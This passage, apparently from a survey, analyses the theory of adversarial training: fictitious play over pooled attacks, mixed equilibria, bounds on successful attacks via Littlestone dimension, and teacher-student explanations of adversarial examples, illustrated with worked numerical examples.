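An example with one feature is enough to show what changes when a learner trains on a pool of old attacks. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from Balcan and colleagues. Let the feature have mean 0.1 in class $+1$, and let $\epsilon=0.25$. Training on clean data gives a positive weight. An attack on a positive weight moves the mean to $0.1-0.25=-0.15$, and an attack on a negative weight moves it to $0.1+0.25=+0.35$. A learner who trains only on the latest attacks therefore gets a negative weight, then a positive one, and keeps alternating indefinitely.

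Now suppose the learner keeps an equal number of attacks from every round and retrains on all of them. The sign of the new weight then depends on the mean of the whole pool.

| Round | Weight under attack | Mean after this attack | Mean of all attacks so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | positive | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| 2 | negative | +0.35 | +0.10 |
| 3 | positive | −0.15 | +0.017 |
| 4 | positive | −0.15 | −0.025 |
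| 5 | negative | +0.35 | +0.05 |

The weight still changes sign, but the swings shrink toward zero. Whenever the sum of the stored means is positive, the next attack subtracts 0.15, and whenever it is negative, the next attack adds 0.35. The sum therefore stays between −0.15 and +0.35, and after $t$ rounds the mean of the pool is within $0.35/t$ of zero.

The best weight goes to zero as the pool's mean $m$ does. The loss at weight $w$ is at least $1-wm+\lambda w^2/2$, and the loss at $w=0$ is exactly 1. The loss at the best weight is therefore at most 1, so the size of that weight is at most $2|m|/\lambda$.

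For the pool to average zero, 70% of it has to come from rounds in which the weight was positive, since $0.7\times(-0.15)+0.3\times0.35=0$. The pool first reaches this mixture after ten rounds, when seven of its ten attacks come from such rounds. The average shift in class $+1$ is then $0.7\times(-0.25)+0.3\times0.25=-0.10$, which is the shift the attacker makes at the Nash equilibrium, although no single attack in the pool makes that shift.

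This is fictitious play, a method that George Brown introduced in 1951 for solving games. In the standard version, each player best responds to the average of the other player's past moves. In the example, only the learner does this, while the attacker responds to the current weight. The result also depends on having only one non-robust feature. With several, the pool mixes rounds in which the attacker shifted many features together, so the pooled features are no longer independent and the argument about signs does not carry over directly.

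### How long averaging can take

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that fictitious play converges in two-player zero-sum games with finitely many moves. But in 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a non-zero-sum variation on rock-paper-scissors in which fictitious play never reaches an equilibrium, as the lecture notes *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) recount.

Even in zero-sum games, convergence can be very slow. Researchers measure it by the duality gap, the total amount the two players could still gain by switching to best responses. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the gap shrinks at least as fast as $t^{-1/2}$ after $t$ rounds. Daskalakis and Pan (2014), in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, found a slower case, but it relied on an adversary to break ties between equally good moves. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for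 Fictitious Play*, found a ten-move game in which the gap shrinks only as $t^{-1/3}$ however ties are broken. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, constructed a game with rate $t^{-1/k}$ for each whole number $k$ from 2 upwards. In their 20-move game with $k=4$, halving the gap takes about 16 times as many rounds. An attacker who can shift features by any amount has infinitely many moves, so neither Robinson's guarantee nor these slow examples apply directly to adversarial training.

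*Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Charles, Wright and colleagues, 2019) found a similar problem in adversarial training itself. It studied linear classifiers on data that a straight boundary can separate with enough room that some classifier withstands every allowed attack. The learner keeps all past attacks and, in each round, picks any classifier that gets the whole pool right. In the worst case, the number of rounds it needs to get a boundary a useful distance from the clean data grows exponentially with the number of features, even with only two training points. This is because the number of boundary directions far enough apart that attacks on one don't affect the others also grows exponentially, and an unlucky learner can go through them one after another. Fitting the pool perfectly doesn't force the learner to choose a good classifier among those that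 fit it. The learner in the one-feature example avoids this problem because its loss and weight penalty single out one best weight.

### Fictitious play with deep networks

*Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Pérolat, Malinowski and colleagues, 2018) applies fictitious play to deep image classifiers. The attacker looks for a universal perturbation, a single pattern that fools the network when added to every image. Each attack therefore takes only as much storage as one image.

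The textbook version would also require storing every past network, because the attacker responds to their average and the final classifier is chosen at random from them. Pérolat and colleagues used a shortcut much like the one-feature example. They kept a single network, trained it on the clean images and all stored perturbations, attacked it, and added the new perturbation to the stored ones.

They tested each network on the most recent perturbation, before it entered training. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 16 brightness steps, the network trained by fictitious play was robust, while standard adversarial training gave no robustness. On CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, accuracy under a smaller attack almost matched accuracy on clean images. But the standard method trained on a separate perturbation for each image, because finding a new universal one for every batch would have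 taken far too long. Some of the advantage of fictitious play may therefore come from training on the same kind of attack as the test, and the experiment can't separate that from the benefit of keeping old attacks. There is also no proof that the networks converge.

### Why randomised classifiers restore an equilibrium

The linear game has an equilibrium with one fixed classifier, but many games do not. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example. Half the inputs belong to class $-1$ and sit at 0 on a line. The other half belong to class $+1$ and are split evenly between the points $-1$ and $+1$. The attacker can move any input by up to 1. The learner can answer "$+1$" either only for inputs below $-1/2$ or only for inputs above $1/2$.

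Either rule alone misclassifies every input under attack. Against the first rule, for example, the attacker moves the inputs at 0 to $-1$ and the inputs at $-1$ to 0, and the rule already misses the inputs at $+1$. If the learner tosses a coin between the rules for each input, the attacker has to guess which way to move the inputs at 0 and is right only half the time, so the error rate falls from 1 to 3/4. If the attacker always moved those inputs to the right, the learner could switch to the first rule and reduce the error rate to 1/2, so the attacker should toss a coin too. When both toss coins, neither can do better by changing strategy. The example depends on the learner having only those two rules, since a rule that always answered "$+1$" would have an error rate of 1/2.

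Meunier and colleagues prove a general version. If both players may randomise and the loss is bounded and meets a mild continuity condition, the game always has approximate equilibria, arbitrarily close to exact. When choices are fixed, the player who moves second has an advantage because they can exploit the other's choice. This advantage disappears when both players randomise, since the expected loss is then linear in each player's probabilities. The attacker may know the learner's probabilities, but not which classifier the learner will draw.

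The learner in the linear game doesn't need to randomize because the loss is convex in the weights. Averaging the weights of several linear classifiers does at least as well on that loss as picking among them at random. This isn't guaranteed for deep networks, so the learner may have to keep the networks separate and choose among them.

Meunier and colleagues trained mixtures of two to four networks on CIFAR-10 and reported robust accuracy only a little more than one percentage point higher than that of a single network with standard adversarial training. Two networks took about four times as long to train as one, and four took about twelve times as long. They kept the better of two runs for each setup, so a difference this small is weak evidence that mixtures are more robust.

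### Small steps instead of full retraining

The proof that the weights flip assumes that the learner fully retrains, finding the best weights for the latest attacks, before the attacker moves again. Most adversarial training of deep networks instead takes one small gradient step before computing new attacks. If the step is small enough, the latest attack is still close to the worst one, so the step lowers the worst-case loss. Full retraining continues long after the weights have changed enough that a different attack would be worse.

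In the one-feature example with $\lambda=1$ and inputs close to their class means, full retraining on the latest attacks swings the weight between −0.15 and +0.35. Gradient steps with a step size of 0.1 bring the weight into the range from −0.015 to +0.035 and keep it there, without any stored attacks.

Balcan and colleagues saw the same pattern on MNIST when they varied the number of gradient steps per round. With one step, alternating training was about as robust as optimal adversarial training. Compared with one step, two steps lowered its robust accuracy by 10 points, and three lowered it by almost 20. Charles and colleagues proved a matching result for their separable data. Gradient steps on fresh attacks reach a boundary that withstands the full budget, and the number of steps needed grows only polynomially as the spare room shrinks, whereas refitting the pool exactly may take exponentially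 many rounds.

The flipping result therefore poorly describes a deep network that sees new attacks at every training step. It is closer to the case of a developer who repeatedly collects attacks on a released model and trains the next version to completion on those alone. Even then it is only an analogy, because deep networks are not linear and their features are not independent. Developers have to measure whether such a model loses its resistance to older attacks, as researchers have done with language models.

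## How many successful attacks a learner needs before none remain

The learner in Charles and colleagues' work could choose any classifier that fitted every attack in its pool, so with unlucky choices it could need exponentially many rounds. A learner that chooses more carefully can sometimes guarantee in advance a maximum number of successful attacks. Montasser and colleagues worked out such guarantees for a learner that doesn't know which changes the attacker may make and finds out only from successful attacks.

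The learner works with a fixed class of rules, such as all linear classifiers, where each rule labels every input "+" or "−". At least one rule in the class must be robustly correct, which means that it gives the right label to every input and to all its allowed alterations. The learner also has an attack oracle, which returns a successful attack on a given input whenever one exists. The basic algorithm, CycleRobust, works as follows:

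1. Send the current rule and the next training input to the attack oracle.
2. If the oracle returns an attack, store it with the label of the original input and update the rule immediately.
3. Continue through the training set, and start again after the last input.
4. Stop after a full pass without a successful attack.

Li and colleagues' loop collects attacks on the whole training set before retraining, whereas CycleRobust updates after each attack. How soon CycleRobust stops depends heavily on the update in step 2.

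### Thresholds on 1,023 points

Suppose the possible inputs are 1,023 points in a row. A threshold rule answers "+" up to some point and "−" after it. The last "+" can fall on any of the 1,023 points, or there may be no "+", so the class has 1,024 rules. The correct rule answers "+" everywhere, and the attacker can move an input to any point. The learner doesn't know the correct rule, but after each attack it can cross out every rule that gets the attacked point wrong.

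A bisecting learner always submits the middle remaining rule. A successful attack to the right of its threshold eliminates that threshold and all lower ones, and a successful attack to the left eliminates that threshold and all higher ones. Each successful attack therefore eliminates at least half of the remaining rules. Halving 1,024 rules ten times leaves one, so at most 10 attacks can succeed.

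A cautious learner starts by labeling every point "−" and moves its threshold only far enough to fit each new attack. If the attacker always picks the leftmost point that the current rule gets wrong, the threshold moves one point at a time.

| Successful attack | Bisecting learner: last "+" before the attack | Rules left afterwards | Cautious learner: last "+" before the attack | Rules left afterwards |
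|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 511 | 512 | none | 1,023 |
| 2nd | 767 | 256 | 1 | 1,022 |
| 3rd | 895 | 128 | 2 | 1,021 |
| 10th | 1,022 | 1 | 9 | 1,014 |
| 1,023rd | (finished) | | 1,022 | 1 |

Both learners fit every stored attack after every update and face the same attacker, so the difference between 10 attacks and 1,023 comes entirely from how they update. If the attacker instead picked at random among the points the rule gets wrong, the cautious learner would meet only about 7.5 successful attacks on average. The bisecting learner never meets more than 10, whatever the attacker picks.

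On the real line, no way of updating the learner limits the number of successful attacks. There is always another point between the rightmost known "+" and the leftmost known "−", and the attacker can succeed there whichever label the learner predicts. However many attacks succeed, some threshold still agrees with all the labels so far.

In *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022) attribute this to the attacker's infinite precision, since each new point takes one more binary digit to write down. They also consider an attacker who can use a point only if the learner's rule and the correct rule disagree at every point within distance $\tau$ of it. For thresholds on an interval of length $B$, the limit becomes $\lfloor\log_2(B/\tau)-1\rfloor$, which is 9 when $B/\tau$ is 1,024. For linear classifiers in several dimensions, they use the Perceptron,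 a learner that shifts its weights a little after each mistake. Its limit is $(B/\tau)^2$, about a million attacks at the same ratio.

### Littlestone dimension

Learning theorists usually measure a class of rules by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. Threshold rules have VC dimension 1. They can give a single point either label, but no threshold rule labels the left of two points "−" and the right one "+". The VC dimension determines roughly how many random examples ordinary learning needs. It is 1 for both the 1,023 points and the real line, so we can't use it to explain why the number of successful attacks is limited on the points but not on the line.

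The Littlestone dimension does explain it. In a game, an examiner names a point, the learner guesses its label, and the examiner declares the guess wrong. The examiner may continue as long as some rule in the class agrees with all the declared labels. The Littlestone dimension, $d$, is the number of wrong guesses the examiner can force from even the best learner. Formally, it is the greatest depth of a complete binary tree with a point at every fork and "+" and "−" on the two branches, such that each path from top to bottom agrees with some rule in the class.

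The Littlestone dimension $d$ is 10 for the 1,024 threshold rules and infinite for thresholds on the real line. For any class of $N$ rules, it is at most $\log_2 N$. A network with a million 16-bit weights can represent at most $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ rules, so its limit is at most 16 million successful attacks, which is too large to be much use in practice.

The best learner in this game is Nick Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm. For each input, it divides the remaining rules by the label they give that input, and it answers with the label whose group has the larger Littlestone dimension. If the remaining rules have dimension $d$, the two groups can't both have dimension $d$, because putting the input on top of their two trees would make a tree of depth $d+1$. Each wrong answer leaves only the other group and so lowers the dimension by at least one, which means at most $d$ attacks succeed.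 For thresholds, this algorithm is bisection.

Montasser and colleagues point out that the same limit holds for a model already in use, even if the attacker is imperfect or changes methods. A successful attack is a labelled input that the learner got wrong, and the argument doesn't depend on how the attacker found it.

### From the training set to new inputs

Every pass of CycleRobust except the last contains at least one successful attack, so there are at most $d+1$ passes. With $m$ training inputs, the oracle therefore has to answer about $md$ queries. The final rule withstands every allowed attack on the training set, and with probability at least $1-\delta$ its robust error on new inputs, the share on which some attack succeeds, is at most

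$$\frac{2}{m-2d}\left(d\ln 4+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

For the threshold example, about 700 training inputs are enough to bring this error below 5% with 95% confidence.

The proof uses the fact that the learner changes its rule only after a successful attack. The final rule therefore depends on at most $d$ training inputs, and running the loop on those alone would produce the same rule. The other inputs work like a test set. If we divide the training set into $2d$ equal groups, at most $d$ of them contain inputs that influenced the rule. The remaining groups hold at least half of the data, and the rule withstands every attack on that data. A rule with robust error above $\epsilon$ would pass such a test with probability at most $(1-\epsilon)^{m/2}$, and there are fewer than $4^d$ ways to choose the groups.

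The number of training inputs a second algorithm needs depends on the VC dimension and a related quantity, but not on $d$. This greatly reduces the number of inputs needed for classes such as linear classifiers, but the number of oracle queries grows exponentially with those two quantities and is still proportional to $d$. Neither algorithm gives a guarantee if $d$ is infinite.

The same three researchers had shown in 2019 that a finite VC dimension is enough for robust learning when the learner knows which changes the attacker may make. Knowing these changes in advance therefore lets a learner robustly learn some classes that it could not learn from seeing attacks alone.

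Extra clean data doesn't remove the need for attacks. To prove this, Montasser and colleagues use two clean inputs, the first point in a row with label "+" and the last with label "−". They choose the correct threshold at random, and the attacker may move each input to any point on that input's side of the threshold. Even a learner that knows everything about the clean inputs still has to locate the threshold. The oracle always returns the wrongly labelled point nearest the clean input, which reveals little about where the threshold is. In their analysis, at least a quarter of the candidate thresholds remain on average after each query. With 1,023 points, any learner therefore needs at least 5 successful attacks, while the bisecting learner needs at most 10.

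For other classes the lower bound is much weaker. If $d$ is 65,536, the general theorem guarantees only that some attacker can succeed twice. The true number is between 2 and 65,536, and closing this gap is an open problem.

### When the search for counterexamples falls short of the attacker

Montasser and colleagues give each attack the label of the original input. Gourdeau and colleagues instead compare the learner with the correct rule at the altered input, as an oracle teacher would. Their learner makes local equivalence queries, in which it submits a rule and a training input, and the oracle either confirms that the rule is correct everywhere within a distance $\lambda$ of that input or returns a counterexample. If $\lambda$ is smaller than $\rho$, the distance the attacker can reach, robust learning is impossible for many classes of rules, no matter how many queries the learner makes.

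The proof uses only two rules for labeling strings of bits. The first labels a string "+" if its first three bits are all 1 and "−" otherwise, and the second requires the first four bits to be 1. Suppose the attacker can flip up to three bits, the learner's queries cover up to two flips, and every input in the data is the string of all zeros. Both rules label every string within two flips of all zeros "−", so the learner's queries can't distinguish them. But the attacker can flip the first three bits, which produces a string that the two rules label differently. Any label the learner gives that string is wrong under one of the rules, so if a coin toss decides which rule is correct, the learner's expected robust error is at least one half.

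The argument also applies to linear classifiers and to any other class that contains two such rules. "Impossible" here means that no learner succeeds for every source of data, and the source in this argument produces only one input. With more varied data, queries around one input may cover what queries around another miss. The result therefore shows that no general guarantee can cover attacks beyond the budget used in training, but it doesn't show that training with too small a budget always fails.

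When $\lambda=\rho$, robust learning becomes possible for any class with finite Littlestone dimension, if we ignore the time needed to compute the updates. The learner needs at most about $md$ queries, as with CycleRobust. For conjunctions, which output "+" only when certain bits have certain values, Gourdeau and colleagues found a fast learner that needs at most $m+2n$ queries for strings of $n$ bits. With 1,000 training inputs of 100 bits each, that is at most 1,200 queries.

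This learner starts by requiring every bit to be both 0 and 1, so it answers "−" to everything. Each counterexample is an input that should have been "+", and the learner drops every requirement that the input violates. It never restores a requirement. Once its rule is correct around a training input, later updates can't make it wrong there, so the learner never has to go back to old inputs. Like the cautious threshold learner, it changes its rule only as much as it must, but here each counterexample removes at least one of only $2n$ requirements.

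Asking for labels near the training inputs is a poor substitute for searching for successful attacks. Gourdeau and colleagues show that, for conjunctions on uniformly random strings, $2^\rho$ random examples and $2^{\rho-1}$ such label queries are not enough to guarantee robust learning against an attacker who can flip $\rho$ bits. For 20 bits, that is about a million examples and half a million queries. Almost every query returns "−", and each such answer rules out very few conjunctions. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) shows that no non-trivial class can be learned robustly from random examples alone for every source of data, even if the attacker can change only one bit.

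### Less hostile counterexamples

Users who report a model's mistakes usually aren't trying to reveal as little as possible. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) studies this milder situation. The learner submits a rule, which is either accepted or answered with an input, from anywhere, on which the rule is wrong. The learner may submit only rules from the class, much as a developer may update a network's weights but keep its architecture.

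Suppose that each of 1,024 rules marks a different one of 1,024 points "+". A hostile environment can force 1,023 queries by always returning the point that the learner's rule marks "+". But a wrong rule differs from the correct one at only two points. If the environment picks between them at random, each counterexample has a one-in-two chance of revealing the correct rule, so the learner needs about two counterexamples on average.

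Braverman and colleagues generalise this to environments they call symmetric, which return the same counterexample if the learner's rule and the correct rule are swapped. Random choice is symmetric, and so is always returning the simplest counterexample. For any finite class, they prove that some learner finishes after an expected number of queries proportional to $d$, and that no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst symmetric environment. Their learner picks its rule at random, with probabilities chosen so that each counterexample lowers the Littlestone dimension at least half the time.

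A learner with a poor update can still make many mistakes in a symmetric environment. The attacker who forced the cautious threshold learner to make 1,023 mistakes was symmetric, because they always returned the leftmost point on which the two rules disagreed. The guarantee also requires the learner to know how the environment chooses counterexamples, and it fails for some infinite classes even when $d$ is 1.

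Users often flag an answer as wrong without supplying the right one, and the bound then grows to the order of $d\,k\log k$, where $k$ is the number of possible labels. This bound is manageable for an image classifier with ten classes but of little use for a model that writes free text, which has far more possible outputs.

### What real training lacks

A perfect attack oracle is generally intractable to build, even for simple sets of allowed changes. With an imperfect attacker such as PGD, the limit of $d$ successful attacks still holds, but a pass with no successful attacks no longer proves that the rule is robust. Montasser and colleagues therefore keep attacking on new inputs until one rule has survived enough attempts in a row. In the threshold example, 108 attempts in a row are enough for an error below 5% with 95% confidence, and the learner needs at most about 1,200 attempts in total.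 Like Li and colleagues' guarantee, this error rate applies only to the attacker used in training.

The class may also contain no robustly correct rule. If the attacker can move a "+" input and a "−" input to the same point, that point enters the pool with both labels. No rule fits both, so CycleRobust never stops. For this case, Montasser and colleagues offer an algorithm that takes a weighted vote among many versions of the learner. When $d$ is finite and there is enough data, its robust error is at most slightly more than twice the best rule's, so if the best rule fails on 20% of inputs, the algorithm could fail on about 40%.

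The limit of $d$ also holds only if each update permanently discards every rule that a stored attack contradicts. A network trained by gradient descent on a sample of its pool may get an old attack wrong again, so the same attack can succeed any number of times. No one can run the Standard Optimal Algorithm on a large network either, since it would have to compute the Littlestone dimension of the remaining rules at each step. Montasser and colleagues noted in 2021 that ordinary adversarial training had no formal guarantee of resisting future attacks, even from the attacker used in training.

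Exact updates are not always necessary. The Perceptron may get old attacks wrong again, but its total number of mistakes is limited because each one moves its weights by at least a minimum amount in the direction of the correct weights. This argument relies on a linear classifier and an attacker with limited precision, and it doesn't carry over to deep networks.

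## A student that cannot tell from its data which rule the teacher uses

Gourdeau and colleagues proved their impossibility result using two rules that agreed on everything the learner could see but disagreed on inputs the attacker could reach. Ma and Ying argue that adversarial examples in general arise this way. Many rules fit the training data, and the student cannot identify from that data which one the teacher uses.

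### Agreement wherever the teacher is certain

In Ma and Ying's framework, the teacher $T$ answers A, B or U (for "uncertain") on every possible input. They call a student $S$ strongly robust if

$$S(x)=T(x)\quad\text{for every } x \text{ with } T(x)=A \text{ or } T(x)=B$$

The definition has no perturbation budget. It requires the student to agree with the teacher on every input that the teacher can label with certainty, even one far from any training example, and allows any answer where the teacher is uncertain. A weaker definition is specific to one attack. It requires agreement on nearly all the inputs that the attack produces and that the teacher can label with certainty.

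One of the paper's examples uses points $(x_1,x_2)$ in the square $[-1,1]^2$. The teacher looks only at $x_1$. It answers A if $x_1$ is at least 0.5, B if $x_1$ is at most −0.5, and U in between. The training data come from only two corners, the upper right, where both coordinates are at least 0.5, and the lower left, where both are at most −0.5. In those corners $x_2$ predicts the label as well as $x_1$ does, so a student that puts its boundary as far as possible from both groups chooses the diagonal $x_1+x_2=0$. Every training point lies at least 0.7 from that line, so no smaller shift of a training point changes the student's answer. But the student answers B at (0.6, −0.9), where the teacher answers A, and it is wrong on an eighth of the region where the teacher answers A or B.

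A student can also change its answer after a tiny shift without making a mistake. Suppose the teacher's two classes fill the upper-left and lower-right quarters of a plane and touch at the centre. A student whose boundary runs through the centre and avoids both quarters agrees with the teacher everywhere. However small the perturbation budget, some inputs near the centre are close enough to the boundary that a shift within the budget changes the student's answer. Both answers are right, because a shift from one quarter to the other changes the correct answer too. People face the same situation when they judge which of two nearly equal objects is larger.

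Distance between images can be just as misleading. Ma and Ying compared an optical illusion that looks like a face with a version that looks like two fish. The Euclidean distance between the two pictures was 43, while the distance between the face and a noisy copy, which still looks like the same face, was 89.

### Asking questions about a parity rule

A student can get the missing information from a passive teacher, which only answers the student's questions, or from an active teacher, which volunteers how it decides, for instance which features it uses. Ma and Ying give the example of a student that generates new inputs, asks a passive teacher for their labels and retrains, which they describe as an interactive form of adversarial training. They claim that a student with a passive teacher sometimes cannot become robust in a reasonable time.

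The proof uses parity rules on strings of $d$ bits. The teacher has a secret set of relevant positions, which always includes the first, and it answers 1 if those positions hold an even number of ones and 0 otherwise. The source produces only two strings, one with all zeros and one with a single 1 at the start. Every possible teacher labels the first string 1 and the second 0, so the training data don't show which other positions are relevant. The attack replaces this source with one that produces all $2^d$ strings equally often.

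The student may then make statistical queries. In each query it specifies a feature $h$, which can be any function from strings to 0 or 1, and the teacher returns the average of $h(x)\,T(x)$ over all strings, to within a tolerance $\alpha$. The student never receives the label of an individual attacked string.

Suppose $d=4$ and positions 1 and 3 are relevant. If the student queries the feature "position 3 holds a 1", the average is 0.25, because half the strings have that feature and the teacher outputs 1 on half of those. The average is also 0.25 for position 2, which is irrelevant. The feature "positions 1 and 2 hold an even number of ones" gives 0.25 too, even though position 1 is relevant. Among features that are parity rules, only the one that uses exactly positions 1 and 3 gives a different average, 0.5.

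With four bits there are only eight possible teachers, so the student can test them one by one, but with 100 bits there are $2^{99}$, or about $6\times10^{29}$. More elaborate features give only limited help. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that one query can noticeably test only about $\alpha^{-2}$ possible rules, where $\alpha$ is the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.001, that is a million rules per query, so the student would need about $6\times10^{23}$ queries.

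Michael Kearns proved in 1993 that no algorithm can learn every parity rule using a number of statistical queries polynomial in $d$, unless the tolerance shrinks faster than any inverse polynomial in $d$. Ma and Ying apply this result to robustness by considering only the strings that start with 0. These are half of all strings, so a student with error $\epsilon$ overall has error at most $2\epsilon$ on them. On these strings, the possible teachers include every parity of the remaining bits, so an efficient student would contradict Kearns's theorem.

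The student then gets an active teacher, who reveals that the rule is a parity. The student may also ask for the label of any string, and it asks about the string of zeros and each string with a single 1.

| String | Teacher's label | What the student learns |
|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 1 | the label to compare the others with |
| 1000 | 0 | position 1 is relevant |
| 0100 | 1 | position 2 is irrelevant |
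| 0010 | 0 | position 3 is relevant |
| 0001 | 1 | position 4 is irrelevant |

In general $d+1$ labels are enough, so 101 labels settle a rule on 100 bits. The training data already contain the first two.

### The hint or the labels

These two results differ in what the student may see, as well as in the teacher's hint. Kearns's theorem applies even to algorithms built only for parity rules, so a student who knows that the rule is a parity still needs exponentially many statistical queries. The improvement comes from letting the student see labels of individual strings. Ma and Ying describe a teacher as passive if it labels inputs that the student generates.

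The student may not need the hint either. It could guess that the rule is a parity, use $d+1$ labels to find the only parity that fits them, and then check it by asking for the labels of 100 random strings. A guess that was wrong on more than 5% of strings would pass that check less than 1% of the time. The student does have to think of parity rules itself, because no small number of labels can determine a completely arbitrary rule.

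Nor does the student have to choose the strings. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) points out that random labelled examples are enough, because each one gives a linear equation that the student can solve by Gaussian elimination. In the four-bit example, write $s_i=1$ if position $i$ is relevant and $s_i=0$ if it is not. The training data give $s_1=1$. Suppose the student then sees three random strings, each with the label 0, which means an odd number of ones in the relevant positions:

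- 1100 gives $s_1+s_2$ odd, so $s_2=0$.
- 0110 gives $s_2+s_3$ odd, so $s_3=1$.
- 0111 gives $s_2+s_3+s_4$ odd, so $s_4=0$.

For a parity rule on 100 bits, 110 random strings determine the rule with probability above 99.9%. Gourdeau proved that parities are exactly learnable from random examples whenever strings that differ in one bit have similar probabilities. A student who has learned the rule exactly is robust against an attacker who can flip any number of bits.

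This weakens the case for an active teacher, because adversarial training also supplies individual labelled examples. If someone collected 110 strings from the attack in Ma and Ying's theorem and a passive teacher labelled them correctly, the student could become strongly robust.

However, elimination requires correct labels, and a few wrong ones can ruin the solution. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) notes that researchers believe parities are computationally hard to learn from noisy examples, even when few positions matter and the noise is very small. Human teachers make labeling errors, and Kearns designed statistical queries to model learning from imperfect data, so they are a reasonable choice for studying a student whose teacher is fallible. But they don't capture everything such a student could do, since *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query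 Model* gives a class of rules that can be learned from noisy labels but not from statistical queries.

### Gradient training as a series of averages

The best reply on Ma and Ying's behalf is that neural networks learn by gradient training, not by Gaussian elimination. Each training step changes the weights by an average, over a batch of examples, of a quantity computed from the input, its label and the current weights. Such an average is close to a statistical query. A network may therefore fail to find the rule even when it has enough labelled strings to determine it, because training uses those strings only through averages.

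According to *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026), a network whose size is proportional to the number of bits can compute any parity, but training cannot find every parity in polynomially many steps if each step of gradient descent counts as a set of statistical queries. This limit follows from Kearns's theorem.

How well the comparison holds depends on the batch size and on how coarsely the computer rounds the gradient. Let $b$ be the batch size, $n$ the number of input bits and $r$ the rounding step, for gradients between −1 and 1. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* that if $b$ is much larger than $\log(n)/r^2$, gradient training on a model of polynomial size can learn only what statistical queries can. If $b$ is below $1/(8r)$, it can imitate any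 algorithm that learns from individual examples, including Gaussian elimination.

With a rounding step of 0.001 and 100 input bits, the first case requires batches of well over four million examples, and the second requires fewer than 125. Many real batches are small enough for the second case, but the imitation requires a network and starting weights designed for it. So the proof that gradient training must fail doesn't apply to small batches, but this doesn't show that an ordinary network would succeed.

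The difficulty also depends heavily on the number of relevant positions. If the teacher uses only $k$ of $n$ positions, the number of queries divided by the squared tolerance must be at least on the order of $n^k$. For three positions out of 100, that is about a million, which a computer can manage. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* reports that ordinary gradient training learns such sparse parities in close to the minimum time this bound allows. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) describes how training gradually strengthens the network's response to the relevant positions during a long period in which its measured performance hardly changes. Such training can therefore learn from a teacher that relies on a few features, and the hardness result is a serious obstacle only when the teacher combines many.

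Like parities, decision trees and finite automata cannot be learned efficiently from statistical queries, according to *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*. But no one knows an efficient way to learn these two from random examples either, so the difficulty may have nothing to do with averages.

Furman and colleagues call such worst cases clearly unrealistic because deep learning works so well in practice. Ma and Ying offer no evidence that people recognise objects by anything like a parity of many features. Their theorem shows that averages can give a student too little information about some teachers, but it does not establish that a human teacher has to be active.

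There is better evidence for the milder claim that extra information from the teacher helps. In *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), a language model has to work out a chain of small parities. Fine-tuning on examples followed by standard reinforcement learning failed, but a method that reveals part of the worked solution during training succeeded.

### Telling the student what to look at

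Ma and Ying tested hints in two small experiments. In the first, each input has 100 numbers between 0 and 1, and the teacher only checks whether the first number is larger than the last. They fitted a linear regression to 1,000 examples of each class. The fitted model gave some weight to all 100 numbers, so an attacker could flip its answer by slightly shifting the 98 that the teacher ignores.

A student told which two numbers mattered learned the score $-2.01x_1+1.98x_{100}$. It can still disagree with the teacher when the two numbers are nearly equal, as with 1 and 1.01. If the student is also told that the teacher's coefficients are whole numbers, it can round its own to −2 and 2, and it then always agrees with the teacher.

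The hints reduced the amount of data the student needed in this experiment, but more data would have had the same effect. The examples vary independently in the 98 irrelevant numbers, so with enough examples a plain regression converges to coefficients of −2 and 2, and zeros everywhere else.

More data of the same kind would not have helped in the second experiment. The task was to tell discs from squares in grey images of 100 by 100 pixels, with shapes of random size and position. In the training set, all 500 squares had a fine checkerboard texture and all 500 discs were plain, so a network could use either shape or texture. For the attack, Ma and Ying tested on plain squares and textured discs.

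The network learned texture. As its accuracy on ordinary test images rose towards 100%, its accuracy on the swapped images fell towards zero. Ma and Ying then gave the network a hint by first passing each image through a filter that replaced every pixel with the brightest value in the 3-by-3 block around it. Every such block inside a textured shape contains some full-brightness pixels, so the filter erases the texture and keeps the shape. With the filter, accuracy on the swapped images was almost as high as on the ordinary ones.

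The experiment is good evidence that a network will rely on a cue its teacher doesn't use if the data allow it. It is weaker evidence that the teacher has to be active, because Ma and Ying did not try the passive alternative of adding some labelled textured discs and plain squares to the training set. Those images would have made texture useless as a cue, though the network might have needed many of them. The hint also depended on someone knowing in advance which wrong cue the network would rely on. The swapped images were a fixed test set, so the result doesn't show how the filtered network would do against an attacker who searched for its remaining weaknesses.

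### When the teacher is a known network

When the teacher is human, nobody can inspect the teacher's rule to check how closely the student has copied it. *Understanding Robustness in Teacher-Student Setting* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by using a fixed network as the oracle teacher, whose output is correct by definition.

Yang and colleagues' theory concerns networks with one hidden layer. Earlier work had shown that if the data vary in every direction and training reaches an ideal end point, each neuron of the teacher has a counterpart in the student whose weights point the same way. Yang and colleagues call this specialisation. They proved that if the data lie in a subspace, the student's weights have to match the teacher's only within that subspace.

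Suppose a teacher neuron and a student neuron each have three inputs, and the third input is zero in all the data. If the teacher's weights are (1, 2, 0) and the student's are (1, 2, 5), they give identical outputs on every training example. The gradient for a weight is proportional to the input it multiplies, so training never changes the student's third weight from its random starting value of 5. An attacker who moves the third input by 0.1 changes the student's weighted sum by 0.5 but does not change the teacher's.

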